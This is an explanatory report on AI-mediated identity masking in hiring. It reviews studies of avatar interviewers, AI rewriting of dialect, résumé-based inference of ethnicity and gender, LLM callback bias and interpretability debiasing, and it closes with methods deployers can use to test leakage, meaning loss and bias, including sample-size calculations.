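An employer that replaces a human interviewer with an avatar removes the interviewer's reactions but shows applicants a new face. In *Skin-Deep Bias*, Lau, Stark and colleagues (2026) had 215 people do a simulated job interview with a lifelike AI avatar. The avatar was Black or white and male or female, and it matched the participant's race, gender, both or neither. It asked questions in real time, and every participant then received the same scripted rejection.

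The Technical University of Munich's *How Avatar Appearances Shape Perceptions of AI Hiring* (2026) measured only how people felt about being judged, because their identities were not hidden and nobody evaluated their answers. When the avatar's race differed from their own, participants were more likely to think the system was ethnically biased, and they spent more time looking at the avatar's face. Trust in the interviewer was high in all four groups.

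People who matched the avatar in only race or only gender rated the outcome as less fair than people who matched it in both or neither. The researchers suggest that mixed signals lead to closer scrutiny. The study needs repeating before an employer acts on this result, because each group had only about 54 people and there was no obvious reason to expect this pattern.

Because everyone received the same rejection, these differences show that people can report more or less bias even when they are treated the same. This is another reason not to read the survey from the Philippines as a measure of recruiters' behavior. An employer could therefore reduce complaints by matching avatars to applicants without making its decisions any less biased.

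The interviewer's identity can affect the judge's decision indirectly, by changing how applicants perform. Lau and colleagues cite a study in which the gender of a chatbot's voice affected applicants' language and confidence, and the ratings interviewers gave them. An interviewer with no face might avoid some of these effects, but the Munich study did not include one.

### What rewriting removes

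People often ask AI to make their writing more professional, which can remove signs of where they come from. In *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?*, Navneet, Chandra and Zhang (2026) ran 1,490 texts through five small open language models and counted how many of 108 features typical of Indian, Singaporean or Nigerian English remained. The models turned "do the needful", an Indian English expression, into "take necessary action", and "Respected sir" into "Hello".

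When asked to make the texts more professional, the models removed 72% of the politeness markers, 56% of the grammatical features and 37% of the distinctive vocabulary, or 53% of the features overall. The paper's headline figure is only 10%, apparently because it averages over all the texts, many of which had none of these features.

Polishing a text with AI removes about half of these expressions, which is a loss for writers who value them. The remaining half can still reveal a writer's origin, so polishing is not a reliable way to hide it. Rewriting can also add signs of identity, such as gendered wording that language models put into résumés.

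Telling the models to preserve regional expressions reduced the loss by 29%. The model that kept the most features also changed the meaning most, by the researchers' measure, so both are worth checking when choosing a model. The study had no human readers, so it can't show whether rewriting changes how a recruiter treats the writer. Removing "kindly", for example, might make the writer seem less respectful to one reader and less old-fashioned to another.

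### Errors and suspicion that fall unequally

An AI interviewer has to convert speech to text before it can respond. If it mishears some groups more often, it asks them worse follow-up questions and produces worse transcripts. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke et al., 2020) tested five commercial systems and found an average word error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Systems have improved much since then, but small differences in accuracy add up over a long answer. If a system gets 95% of one group's words right and 90% of another's, and the errors are independent, it will transcribe a ten-word sentence perfectly 60% of the time for the first group and 35% for the second.

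In the Philippine trial, about 7% of the AI's interviews failed for technical reasons, and another 5% ended because the applicant did not want to talk to an AI. Either problem could create a gap between groups before recruiters review any interviews. Recruiters in the trial could catch mistakes by listening to the recording as well as reading the transcript, but they would not have the recording to check if the audio were deleted to hide applicants' voices.

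Readers may also penalize people they suspect of using AI. In *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (2024), Kadoma and colleagues asked people to evaluate fictional freelance writers. When evaluators suspected AI use, they rated the writing lower and were less willing to hire the writer. The evidence was mixed on whether they suspected some demographic groups more than others. An applicant who uses AI to hide a non-native style may therefore avoid one penalty but incur another, as the juniors did when their views appeared under the AI's name. An employer could reduce this risk by having the same system rewrite every application and telling recruiters so.

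### Agents that bargain for people

AI agents can also negotiate for people who never meet. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra asked participants to write instructions for agents that would buy and sell a used car. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so any price in between left both better off. Participants all had the same goal, because they earned a larger bonus if their agents captured more of the $4,000 difference.

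Although the agents had no information about the people they represented, those people's characteristics, including gender and personality, explained about 17% of the variation in results. The text of the instructions explained 63%. Some patterns were the reverse of those in negotiations between humans. The results varied at least as much as when people bargained for themselves.

The other side's agent could not discriminate by looking up a person's gender, so the differences must have come through the instructions, perhaps because some people are better at directing an AI, a skill that Imas and colleagues call "machine fluency". Such differences resemble disparate impact more than disparate treatment. Hiding people's names would not remove them, but offering everyone the same well-tested instructions might.

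The quality of the agent matters too. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, agents traded employees' belongings for them in four parallel markets. The Decoder reported that in two of these, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5 or a smaller, weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus agents earned $2.68 more per item when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying, according to Practical Ecommerce. These differences are sizable compared with the average deal of about $22 in the market where everyone had Opus. If one group can afford the stronger model less often, it will get worse deals even when nobody knows who its members are.

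### Who bears the cost of the judge's bias

One objection to masking is that it puts the burden of change on the person facing bias rather than the person who holds it. A worker gives up an accent because a customer dislikes it, or a junior gives up authorship because seniors ignore them. The customer and the seniors keep their bias and can act on it the next time they know who is speaking. Lee and Lee similarly argue that AI should encourage a group to reflect, not replace the organization's own responsibility. They add that the organizations that most need such systems may be the least likely to adopt them.

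People need jobs now and can't wait for every recruiter to become fair, which is a good reason to offer them protection. Most applicants in the Philippine trial chose the AI when they could. But someone who hides their identity because they expect discrimination may still find doing so a burden. The juniors in Lee's experiment were less satisfied when they had a private channel, even though they were free to ignore it.

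The objection is much stronger against some forms of masking than others. When an employer removes names from every application, the recruiter loses some information and applicants do nothing extra. Accent conversion changes how a worker speaks, and mainly workers with stigmatized accents have to use it. An organization can reduce the burden by applying the mask to everyone and altering what the judge receives rather than asking people to alter themselves. It can also let people claim credit for their words after the decision, though Lee's experiment did not test this.

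### Forms of mediation without a trial of real decisions

Of these forms of mediation, only AI interviews have been tested in large randomized trials in real hiring. But Jabarian and Henkel do not compare offers by group in their main results, and Avery and colleagues compared shortlists by group, not offers.

The evidence about discrimination is weaker for the other forms. The test of anonymous restatement used assigned roles and invented decisions, and everyone in the avatar study was rejected. The voice modulation test used live interviews but was too small to detect a moderate bias. Quamer and colleagues' tests of accent conversion did not measure how customers treated workers, and the bargaining experiments had no judge who could see one person's identity but not another's.

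None of these studies tested rewriting by randomly giving real employers either an applicant's own words or an AI's version, and then comparing job offers across groups.

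## How much identity survives AI masking of résumés

A reader may be able to work out an applicant's identity from a résumé without a name but not use it in the decision. For example, a recruiter may infer from the mention of a mosque that Farida Khan is probably Muslim and still judge her only on her experience. To test whether identity can be recovered, researchers ask a person or a model to guess the applicant's group. To test whether it is used, they change only the signs of identity, as in name-swap experiments, and check whether the decision changes.

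### Guessing ethnicity and gender without a name

Tan and colleagues started with one résumé, without a name, for each of 100 job advertisements in Singapore. They made 40 more versions of each by adding a section with ethnic and gender markers, five for each of eight groups: Chinese, Malay, Indian and Caucasian men and women. This gave 4,100 résumés. One version for a Malay man lists English and Malay, the martial art silat, crowd control at a mosque, and gym workouts.

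The recovery scores are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. For example, a model might label 80 résumés as Malay, 72 of them correctly, when 100 résumés have Malay markers. Its precision is 72/80, or 0.9, and its recall is 72/100, or 0.72. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which here is 0.8. A perfect score is 1.

The tested models guessed ethnicity with an F1 of 0.925 to 0.997, averaged over the groups, and gender with an F1 of 0.911 to 0.980. Random guessing would score about 0.25 for ethnicity and 0.5 for gender. These results are probably close to an upper limit, because the markers were stereotypical and the prompt told the models to guess from stereotypes. The prompt gave an example in which Italian, Spanish and rugby pointed to a Caucasian man.

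To find out which cues mattered, they removed one kind at a time. The table shows the results for Gemini 3 Flash.

| Cues left on the résumé | Ethnicity F1 | Gender F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Languages | 0.97–0.99 | 0.47 |
| Languages, activities | 0.97–0.99 | 0.77 |
| Languages, activities, volunteering | 0.97–0.99 | 0.86 |
| All four | 0.97 | 0.98 |

Languages alone were enough to reveal ethnicity. They said nothing about gender, which the model inferred from several weaker cues that added up.

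People could also infer identity from these cues. Tan and colleagues asked 32 professionals in Singapore to guess the ethnicity and gender behind five résumés each, revealing the cues one kind at a time. With no cues, the readers answered "cannot determine" for ethnicity 87.5% of the time. With all four kinds, they gave that answer 3.8% of the time, and nobody mistook one ethnicity for another. They still couldn't determine gender in 22.5% of cases, but were nearly always right when they did guess.

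This shows what people can infer when asked, but a recruiter skimming for qualifications may never think about the applicant's ethnicity. A model processes every word, so it is less likely to miss a cue, although the cue may not affect its decision.

### Which groups did better in Singapore

Tan and colleagues then had 18 models judge the résumés in two ways. In the first, a model compared each résumé with the extra section to the version without it, and could declare a tie. In the second, it scored each résumé from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted how often each group's résumés received the highest score given for a job.

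In the comparisons, résumés with the extra section won about 60% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. Models therefore favored résumés with the section, whichever group it pointed to. The table shows the averages by ethnicity, calculated from the study's results for different types of job. The last column counts how many of each group's ten sets of markers list an activity with a leadership role or rank.

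| Ethnicity suggested | Win rate against the version without the section | Sets with a leadership role |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 63% | 7 of 10 |
| Caucasian | 60% | 3 of 10 |
| Malay | 59% | 0 of 10 |
| Indian | 58% | 1 of 10 |

Chinese men did best of the eight groups in both the comparisons and the scoring. Indian candidates did worst in the comparisons, and Malay women in the scoring. The average group reached the top score in about 30% of jobs, and the best and worst groups were six to seven percentage points apart. Asking the models to explain their decisions did not reliably narrow the gaps.

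Leadership roles, rather than ethnicity, could explain the order of the groups. Four of the five sets of markers for Chinese men include one: hardware lead of a robotics club, cadet sergeant, basketball captain and president of a chess club. A model that credited leadership would rank the groups in roughly this order even if it ignored ethnicity. The 18 models agreed fairly well on the order, but they all read the same sets, so their agreement doesn't rule this out.

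Tan and colleagues partly addressed this problem by testing four models on résumés that differed only in the languages listed. Résumés listing Mandarin did best with all four models. The gap between the best and worst language groups ranged from 0.8 percentage points for Mistral Small 3.2 to 13.3 for GPT-5 mini. However, Mandarin is also a useful skill in Singapore, even when a job advertisement doesn't ask for it. The study therefore gives strong evidence that models can recover ethnicity, but much weaker evidence that they use it.

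### Résumés with identical languages

Chen and Xiao (2026) point out in *Beyond the Name* that Tan and colleagues always removed languages last, and so never tested how well the other cues reveal ethnicity on their own. An employer can easily delete a list of languages, but signs of ethnicity in sentences about community work or hobbies are harder to remove.

Chen and Xiao therefore gave every résumé the same line listing English at a professional level. They wrote 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney and made 31 versions of each, 620 in all. One version had no markers of background, and the others suggested an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background through explicit, moderate or faint cues. They tested nine open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

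On average, the models identified the right group for 75.7% of résumés. Every model was right every time when the cues were explicit, but only 8.6% to 69.0% of the time, depending on the model, when they were faint. Random guessing among the five groups would be right 20% of the time, though the models could also answer "cannot determine".

Deleting the languages is therefore not enough to hide ethnicity. Because the models varied widely in how often they picked up faint cues, an employer can't learn how much a résumé reveals about identity by testing it on a single model. The models were fairly small, with 8 to 36 billion parameters, and larger ones may pick up faint cues more often.

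### Why the two studies disagree about outcomes

Chen and Xiao found almost no effect on decisions. When models scored the résumés, any general difference between minority and Anglo candidates was under 0.13 points out of 100. Most models recommended every candidate for the shortlist, which left no differences to measure.

The result was different when Chen and Xiao had the models compare résumés in pairs without allowing ties. Minority candidates were then selected at 0.39 times the rate of Anglo candidates. If every pair has one winner, this is equivalent to the minority candidate winning about 28 of every 100 comparisons. When they allowed ties, the disparity disappeared, and seven of the nine models returned a tie in at least 94% of comparisons.

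Models that had to choose mostly picked whichever résumé came first. They also favored résumés with an extra section over those without one, especially when the section suggested no particular group. Chen and Xiao conclude that the forced choice created the apparent discrimination.

Tan and colleagues' prompt allowed ties, and they showed each pair in both orders, so their results can't be dismissed for the same reason. The disagreement comes more from three other differences between the studies.

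- **Content.** Tan and colleagues' résumés differed in languages and leadership roles, which an employer might value for their own sake. Chen and Xiao kept the languages identical.
- **Models.** Tan and colleagues included larger commercial models. In their language test, the gap was largest for a commercial model and smallest for an open-weight one of about the size that Chen and Xiao used.
- **Measure of success.** A tiny difference in scores can produce a visible difference in who comes top.

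To illustrate the last of these, suppose a model gives every résumé 85 points, except that in six of 100 jobs it gives Chinese men 86. Their average is only 0.06 points higher, well within Chen and Xiao's limit. But they get the top score in all 100 jobs, while the other groups get it in 94, which is about the gap Tan and colleagues found. Chen and Xiao also counted top scores, but they used only 20 basic résumés, so a gap of six percentage points amounts to about one résumé, and their results were too imprecise to detect it.

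Which measure matters depends on how the employer uses the scores. A difference of a tenth of a point hardly matters if the employer interviews everyone above 70, but it can decide who gets an interview if only the top scorers are invited. The forced choice can also resemble real hiring, because an employer with ten interview slots and 40 equally good candidates has to break the ties somehow, though drawing lots would be fairer than asking a model to pick.

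A better test would give both small and large models résumés that list the same languages and equivalent activities. It would use at least 100 basic résumés and include candidates close to the cut-off, where a small preference can change the decision. Until someone runs that test, Chen and Xiao's result is the better evidence on whether ethnicity itself changes scores, but only for small models.

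### Testing whether a model uses identity

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested more directly whether models use identity cues. They added membership in a college's alumni network to anonymized résumés. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or mostly white (Georgetown or Emory). When the prompt also described the employer, models favored candidates from the historically Black colleges.

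This alone doesn't show that the models used race, because colleges also differ in prestige and in what they teach. Karvonen and Marks therefore changed how the models represented race internally.

1. They gave each model short texts about people whose race was clear, and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes while reading.
2. They averaged the activations for Black people and for white people. The difference between the averages gave them a "race direction", u.
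3. While the model read a résumé, they moved its activations, v, to the midpoint, b, between the two groups: v′ = v − (v · u − b)u. They did the same for gender.

The college résumés and a second test had shown gaps of up to 7.6 percentage points in interview rates. The edit usually reduced these to below 2.5 points. It would have made little difference if the models had responded only to the colleges' prestige, so this is good evidence that they were using race. However, the edit might also have removed other information that lies along the same direction.

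This change lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points. An employer can make it only with access to the model's internal workings, which companies that sell closed models don't usually provide.

Reading a model's explanations is not a reliable way to detect bias. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 résumés for which changing the candidate's apparent race or gender had reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision. The model's reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

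A gap in outcomes doesn't prove that a model used applicants' identity. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* reports how general-purpose models scored about 10,000 real applications after software had removed names, locations and contact details. Depending on the model, the selection rate for the least-selected racial group was 0.64 to 0.81 times the rate for the most-selected group. The hiring company Eightfold, whose employees did the study, reported a ratio of 0.96 for its own model.

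These applicants differed in experience and education as well as race. The general-purpose models could have inferred race and marked some groups down, or they could have given weight to qualifications that are less common in some groups. The second possibility would raise a question of disparate impact, which better masking would not fix.

Identity can also leak without having much effect. In *Prioritize, Don't Decide*, Mohammadi, Sparla and colleagues (2026) audited a tool that suggests the order in which hiring committees at Dutch universities should read CVs. Its redaction step removed 96.6% of surnames from 300 artificial CVs, leaving about ten with a surname. But swapping the names for others that suggested a different gender or ethnicity moved scores by only about 0.6 points out of 100, compared with 0.49 for changing the phone number, which should not matter.

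### When names are visible, the bias can go either way

The effect of masking also depends on how the model would have responded to the name. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models pairs of applications that were identical except for a distinctively Black or white name, and asked whether to invite each candidate to a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs for race. Thirteen of the models also judged 48,048 pairs that differed in gender. The table shows the callback gaps for six models in percentage points.

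| Model and release | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, 2023 | 2.1 in favor of white names | 1.9 in favor of men |
| Claude 3 Haiku, 2024 | No clear gap | 5.8 in favor of women |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 2024 | 3.0 in favor of Black names | 0.8 in favor of women |
| DeepSeek V3.1, 2025 | 1.0 in favor of Black names | 2.1 in favor of women |
| GPT-5.4 mini, 2026 | No clear gap | No clear gap |
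| GLM-5.1, 2026 | 1.6 in favor of Black names | 0.7 in favor of women |

Only GPT-3.5 Turbo favored white candidates. The gap in its acceptance rates looks small partly because it accepted 91% of all applications, but it rejected Black candidates about a quarter more often than white ones.

Gao and colleagues describe a reversal between generations of models, which they think came from changes in how companies train models to behave. But their evidence for the older generation comes from a single model. There is clearer evidence that the direction of bias varies among models in use at the same time. Hiding names would help Black applicants with GPT-3.5 Turbo and hurt them slightly with Llama 3.1 8B, much as masking hurt women when Australian officials were favoring them. An employer that switches models could therefore reverse the effect of its mask without noticing.

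The direction and size of the bias also depend on the setting. The models Karvonen and Marks studied showed little bias in simple tests, but they favored Black and female candidates by up to 12 points when the prompt described a real company's culture or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. In Singapore, where most people are Chinese, models gave the best results to résumés with Chinese markers.

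When Gao and colleagues swapped names on résumés, GPT-4o mini slightly favored Black names. In Eightfold's data, the related model GPT-4o scored real résumés with the names removed, and gave above-median scores to 66% of Black applicants, 69% of white applicants and 77% of Asian applicants. A model can favor a group's names and still select fewer of its members because of the other content of their résumés, so its use of names and its outcomes need separate tests.

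### Identity that the mediator writes in

An AI mediator can also add new signs of identity. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* tested this with 30 real profiles from a German job-matching company, none of which included a name, gender or ethnicity. The researchers paired each profile with 40 invented names, German or Turkish and male or female, and asked AI models to write a résumé for each pairing, for a total of 1,200 per model.

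After deleting the names and neutralizing gendered words, researchers trained a simple classifier on word frequencies and tested it on profiles left out of training.

| Model that wrote the résumés | AUC for gender | AUC for ethnicity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.900 | 0.499 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.915 | 0.540 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.754 | 0.503 |

The qualifications were the same for men and women, so the signal must have come from how the models responded to the names. They wrote *Fachkraft*, a neutral word for a skilled worker, more often for women's names. For men's names, GPT-4o mini tended to write *Fachmann*, and Gemini tended to write *Profi*. The neutralizing step changed *Fachmann* and *Fachfrau* into a single form but left *Fachkraft* separate, so the choice between them still revealed gender.

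A recruiter who reads one résumé is unlikely to learn anything from the word *Fachkraft*. Software that has processed thousands of résumés could learn the pattern, and if it was trained on biased decisions, it could use the word to mark women down. The study did not test whether any hiring system does this. Its classifier used only single words, so a more capable model might find signs of ethnicity that this one missed.

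*Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025) found the opposite pattern when models summarized résumés whose names suggested different races and genders. The summaries hardly varied with gender, but several models' summaries varied with race. For Mixtral 8x7B, 16.8% of the statistical tests showed a difference. An employer can't assume that a mediator neutral about one characteristic is neutral about others, or that results in English apply to German.

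An employer who wants an AI to rewrite or summarize applications without revealing applicants' identities should remove identifying details before giving the applications to the AI.

1. Ordinary software replaces the name and contact details with an application number, and stores them separately.
2. A redaction tool removes names, titles and gendered words from the rest of the text.
3. The AI rewrites or summarizes only the redacted text.
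4. Staff use the application number to find the person's details when they send the invitation.

If an employer has an AI rewrite a résumé before deleting the name, the AI may write the name's associations into the text. Redaction tools can also miss names. Mohammadi and colleagues found that their tool missed any name with a middle initial, such as "Ada K. Lovelace". With this fixed, the tool removed 96.6% of surnames, up from 92.3%.

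Even when redaction comes first, any cues it leaves will reach the AI and might affect its wording. Many applicants also use AI to write their résumés before sending them to the employer. The German study suggests that these applicants leave their names out of the prompt.

### What heavier masking costs

Removing more cues from a résumé makes the applicant's identity harder to infer, but at some point it also removes evidence of ability. Parasurama and Sedoc (2021) measured this trade-off in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, using 709,000 real résumés from eight US technology companies. They matched men and women with similar experience, education and skills, then removed more and more signs of gender.

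| What they removed | Predictor | AUC for gender |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Word frequencies | 0.85 |
| Names, email addresses and links | Word frequencies | 0.78 |
| Also gendered words, such as "waitress" | Word frequencies | 0.75 |
| Also hobbies | Word frequencies | 0.75 |
| The same | Language model | 0.82 |
| Also the 10,000 most revealing words | Language model | 0.72 |
| Also the 20,000 most revealing words | Language model | 0.64 |
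| Also the 40,000 most revealing words | Language model | 0.54 |

Switching to a stronger predictor undid most of the apparent gain from masking. The language model dates from 2020, so current models could probably recover more information about identity. Parasurama and Sedoc also didn't retrain it after removing the words, and retraining might have let it use other clues.

Removing hobbies made almost no difference here, though hobbies and activities revealed gender in the Singapore study. Tan and colleagues gave every candidate gender-stereotypical hobbies, while real applicants often list none, or list hobbies that are only weakly linked to gender.

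Parasurama and Sedoc could reduce the AUC to about 0.7 before a résumé-screening model began to perform worse, because hiding gender further also removed information the model needed. But they measured its performance by how well it predicted which applicants had received callbacks. If the recruiters were biased, some of the lost accuracy came only from the model copying their bias less, so heavier masking may harm screening less than it appears to.

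Removing telltale words has also had limited success in hiding gender in recommendation letters. *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (2026) studied letters for a medical residency program in which all names and pronouns had been replaced with female ones. Models still identified the applicant's gender 63% of the time, and removing the most revealing words lowered this only to 60%. Both figures are modest, so a person reading a single letter would learn little about the applicant's gender from these cues.

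Rewriting can keep more of the meaning than deleting words, but it can also introduce errors. *Foundation Models at Work* (2025) used AI to make job advertisements more inclusive. In a few of the 400 advertisements it examined, the rewrite changed facts, turning "NVIDIA" into "MIT" and "Princeton" into "Paris". A similar error in a résumé could lose the applicant a job or make them look dishonest.

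Tests of masking therefore have to check both what a mask misses and what it removes by mistake. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) evaluates a tool that passes résumés to an AI, counting how many personal details the redaction catches and how many business terms it leaves in place.

Deciding what to mask is hardest when a fact both reveals identity and is relevant to selection. Mohammadi and colleagues' tool keeps the names of universities because they help to predict which candidates a committee will want. Masking the names changed scores by about one point out of 100 and didn't change the share of applications a committee had to read to find nearly all the suitable candidates. But the universities in the test were invented, so the effect could be larger with real ones. In Canada's trial, where reviewers couldn't see schools or employers, fewer candidates outside visible minorities passed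 the screening.

An employer can sometimes keep the relevant part of a fact and drop the rest. If a job requires Mandarin, the masked résumé can state that the applicant meets the language requirement without listing their other languages. If the job has no language requirement, the employer can leave languages out. Khan's volunteering could appear as "organized weekly events for a local charity", which keeps her experience and hides her religion. This works only if her original application describes what she did. If it says only "volunteers at a mosque", the AI would have to invent the events.

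## How a deployer can test a masking system

Masking helped women in Gothenburg and hurt minority candidates in France, so a deployer cannot assume that results from elsewhere will hold for its own recruiters. It can start with cheap tests that need only old files and end with a randomized trial on real cases. If an early test goes badly, the deployer can avoid paying for the trial and exposing applicants to a faulty masking system.

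### Measuring the gap before masking

A mask's effect depends on how recruiters already treat each group, so the deployer first has to know how each group fares without the mask.

Suppose an employer interviewed 20% of the men who applied and 14% of the women. The selection-rate ratio is 0.7, low enough to be a warning sign. But this gap alone doesn't show that recruiters discriminated against women. The women may have had less experience, or applied for more competitive jobs. Comparing similarly qualified applicants for the same vacancy removes some of these differences.

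The employer can also run a name-swap test on its own recruiters, as the Australian government did, although recruiters who know about the test may take more care to be fair. If the records show a gap and the name-swap test doesn't, the most likely cause is a difference in qualifications or a criterion such as unbroken employment, and hiding names won't change either.

The employer needs records of about 610 applicants from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a six-point gap. It should calculate the gap separately for each job where it has enough applicants, because an average over many jobs can look fair even when some jobs have a gap.

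### How a pooled audit can hide gaps within jobs

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford-led study, shows how much an average can hide. It uses records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games. The data cover 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

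Applicants play 12 or 16 games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the game play of at least 50 of the client's current employees from that of random people in its database. The model then scores each applicant and recommends those who score above 0.5, who make up 58% of the applicants for a position on average. Employers usually reject the rest without a human review.

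The model's only input is how people play, with no name, address or school, so the process resembles a heavily masked application. The company also tries to remove bias from each model. Bommasani and colleagues cite a pymetrics-funded review of seven models, which found that the company did constrain them during training to avoid racial disparities.

Bommasani and colleagues flagged a position if a group's selection-rate ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. They tested only positions where at least 30 applicants had reported their race.

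| Group | Recommended, all positions pooled | Ratio to white applicants | Positions tested | Positions flagged for this group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 10.6% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 0.8% |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 0.5% |

Every pooled ratio is well above 0.8, which matches what pymetrics published. Yet 26% of Black people's applications and 15% of Asian people's went to positions flagged for a disparity against their group. If all applications to those positions had been recommended at the rate of the most-recommended group, about 11,500 more applications from Black people and 29,300 more from Asian people would have gone forward.

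With hundreds of positions to test, some will look biased by chance. The last column therefore uses the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to 5%. Without it, the figure for Black applicants would be 17.6%.

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* explains the pooling problem with a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs. With invented numbers, it could look like this:

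| Job | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Ratio, Black to white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 250 of 500 | 325 of 500 | 1.3 |
| Finance | 250 of 500 | 175 of 500 | 0.7 |
| Both pooled | 500 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 | 1.0 |

Grouping similar jobs still hid disparities in the pymetrics data. In computer and mathematical jobs, the overall ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the threshold, but 17% of the individual positions were flagged. An employer with too few applicants for one job should therefore combine several years of data for that job before combining different jobs.

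About 60% of the applicants did not report their race. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted the disparities as a result, because they could not test many positions or count many of the people affected. But people who report their race may fare differently from those who don't, which could bias the rates in either direction. The study also measured recommendations rather than offers, and it could not check whether the models picked good workers. Its results justify investigating the flagged positions but do not prove that any employer broke the law.

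It also reports that 4% of the people who applied to ten positions screened by the vendor pymetrics received no recommendation, more than chance would produce if the decisions were independent. In Kline and colleagues' experiment with 108 large companies, rejections followed the pattern expected by chance. A masking tool shared by many employers could likewise make the same mistake about the same person at every one of them. No single employer could see this in its own records, so the vendor would have to check for it.

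### Measuring what the mask leaks

The deployer can test for leakage on past applications before using the mask on new ones.

1. Take at least 400 past applications from people who reported their group, and mask them exactly as the live system would.
2. Ask people who know the job and the area to estimate, for each masked application, the probability that the applicant belongs to a given group. Give them some practice first. In the San Francisco charging pilot, the reader saw the right answers for 15 redacted reports before starting.
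3. Train a classifier on the masked text and test it on applications it has not seen. Include the number of times each placeholder appears, because a file full of "[neighborhood]" labels may itself be a clue.
4. Train a second classifier on only the information that the judge can't do without, such as the required qualifications. This is the minimum-information baseline.
5. Train a third on the full, unmasked file.

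The three AUCs show how much avoidable leakage is left:

share remaining = (masked − baseline) ÷ (full − baseline)

If the AUC is 0.90 for the full file, 0.70 for the masked file and 0.60 for the baseline, a third of the avoidable signal remains. The deployer should decide what the baseline includes before seeing any results, because adding the whole job history, for example, would raise the baseline AUC and make a leaky mask look nearly perfect.

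Leakage can also differ by group. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues trained classifiers to recognize cases with a Black, Hispanic or white suspect from the redacted reports:

| Suspect's group | AUC from the charge only | AUC from the redacted report |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Hispanic | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| White | 0.55 | 0.69 |

The redacted report barely helped a classifier identify Hispanic suspects beyond what the charge alone revealed, but it helped a good deal with Black and white suspects. The Hispanic result is less reliable because the police rarely recorded suspects as Hispanic, so the researchers inferred ethnicity partly from surnames. They couldn't test the full file for this group because a classifier that saw the names would have reproduced the labels perfectly. Deployers can avoid this problem by using the ethnicity that applicants report themselves.

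A low AUC for human readers is not enough if an AI system will read the masked text, since models often detect cues that people miss. The deployer should repeat the test whenever a stronger classifier becomes available.

### Checking that the meaning survives

A mask may delete more evidence of ability for one group than for another. For instance, a tool that removes the names of foreign employers deletes more of this evidence from immigrants' applications.

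To check for this, the deployer can take 100 applications from each group and have one person list the job-relevant facts in each original. A second person then marks which of them remain in the masked version and notes anything the system has added. Suppose the average application contains 20 relevant facts, and the mask keeps 98% of them for men and 92% for women. The average man's application then loses 0.4 facts and the average woman's loses 1.6, so the mask puts women at a disadvantage before a recruiter sees the applications. If the system uses AI interviewers, the comparison should also cover their transcripts, because speech recognition can make more errors with some groups' speech.

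### Swapping identities

The next test shows whether identity still changes the decision. The deployer copies an application, changes only the signs of identity, and sends both versions through the whole system, including the mask, any rewriting and the final judge. If the mask hides everything that changed, the two versions should receive the same result. AI systems can give different answers to the same input, so the deployer should also send some unchanged applications through twice to measure how much the results vary by chance.

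The simplest method is to score each application separately. If the judge compares two applications side by side, it needs the option to declare a tie, because forced choices made it look as if there was discrimination in Chen and Xiao's tests. It should also compare each pair in both orders. A model that always picks the first application will then choose each version once, which the tester counts as no preference.

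Suppose a model compares 200 pairs, each consisting of a man's and a woman's version of one application, in both orders.

| Result over both orders | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Tie both times | 150 |
| Whichever came first won | 20 |
| The man's version won both times | 20 |
| The woman's version won both times | 10 |

Only the last two rows are evidence of a preference. A split at least as uneven as 20 to 10 would occur by chance about one time in ten, so the deployer needs more pairs before drawing a conclusion.

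The wording of the inserted cues matters too. Chen and Xiao wrote two different texts for each combination of group and cue strength, so that one well-written sentence could not make a whole group look better. They also kept the rest of the résumé identical, character for character.

### Randomizing real cases

To learn how recruiters will treat real applicants, whose records differ in many ways at once, the deployer has to run a trial, because invented pairs can't show this. Within each job, software randomly assigns each new application to masked or unmasked review before anyone reads it. The deployer then compares the gap between groups under masked review with the gap under unmasked review.

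The employer in the earlier example interviews 20% of men and 14% of women without masking. Suppose masking would bring both rates to 17%, a six-point change in the gap. The trial has four cells: men and women, each with and without masking. The number of cases needed in each is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) + p₃(1 − p₃) + p₄(1 − p₄)] ÷ d²

where the four values of p are the selection rates in the cells and d is the change in the gap. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real, known as 80% power. Here

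n = 7.84 × (0.1600 + 0.1204 + 0.1411 + 0.1411) ÷ 0.06² ≈ 1,225

or 4,900 applications in all. This is four times as many as it takes to detect the six-point gap itself, because the trial has to measure two gaps and then compare them. Less favorable conditions raise the number further.

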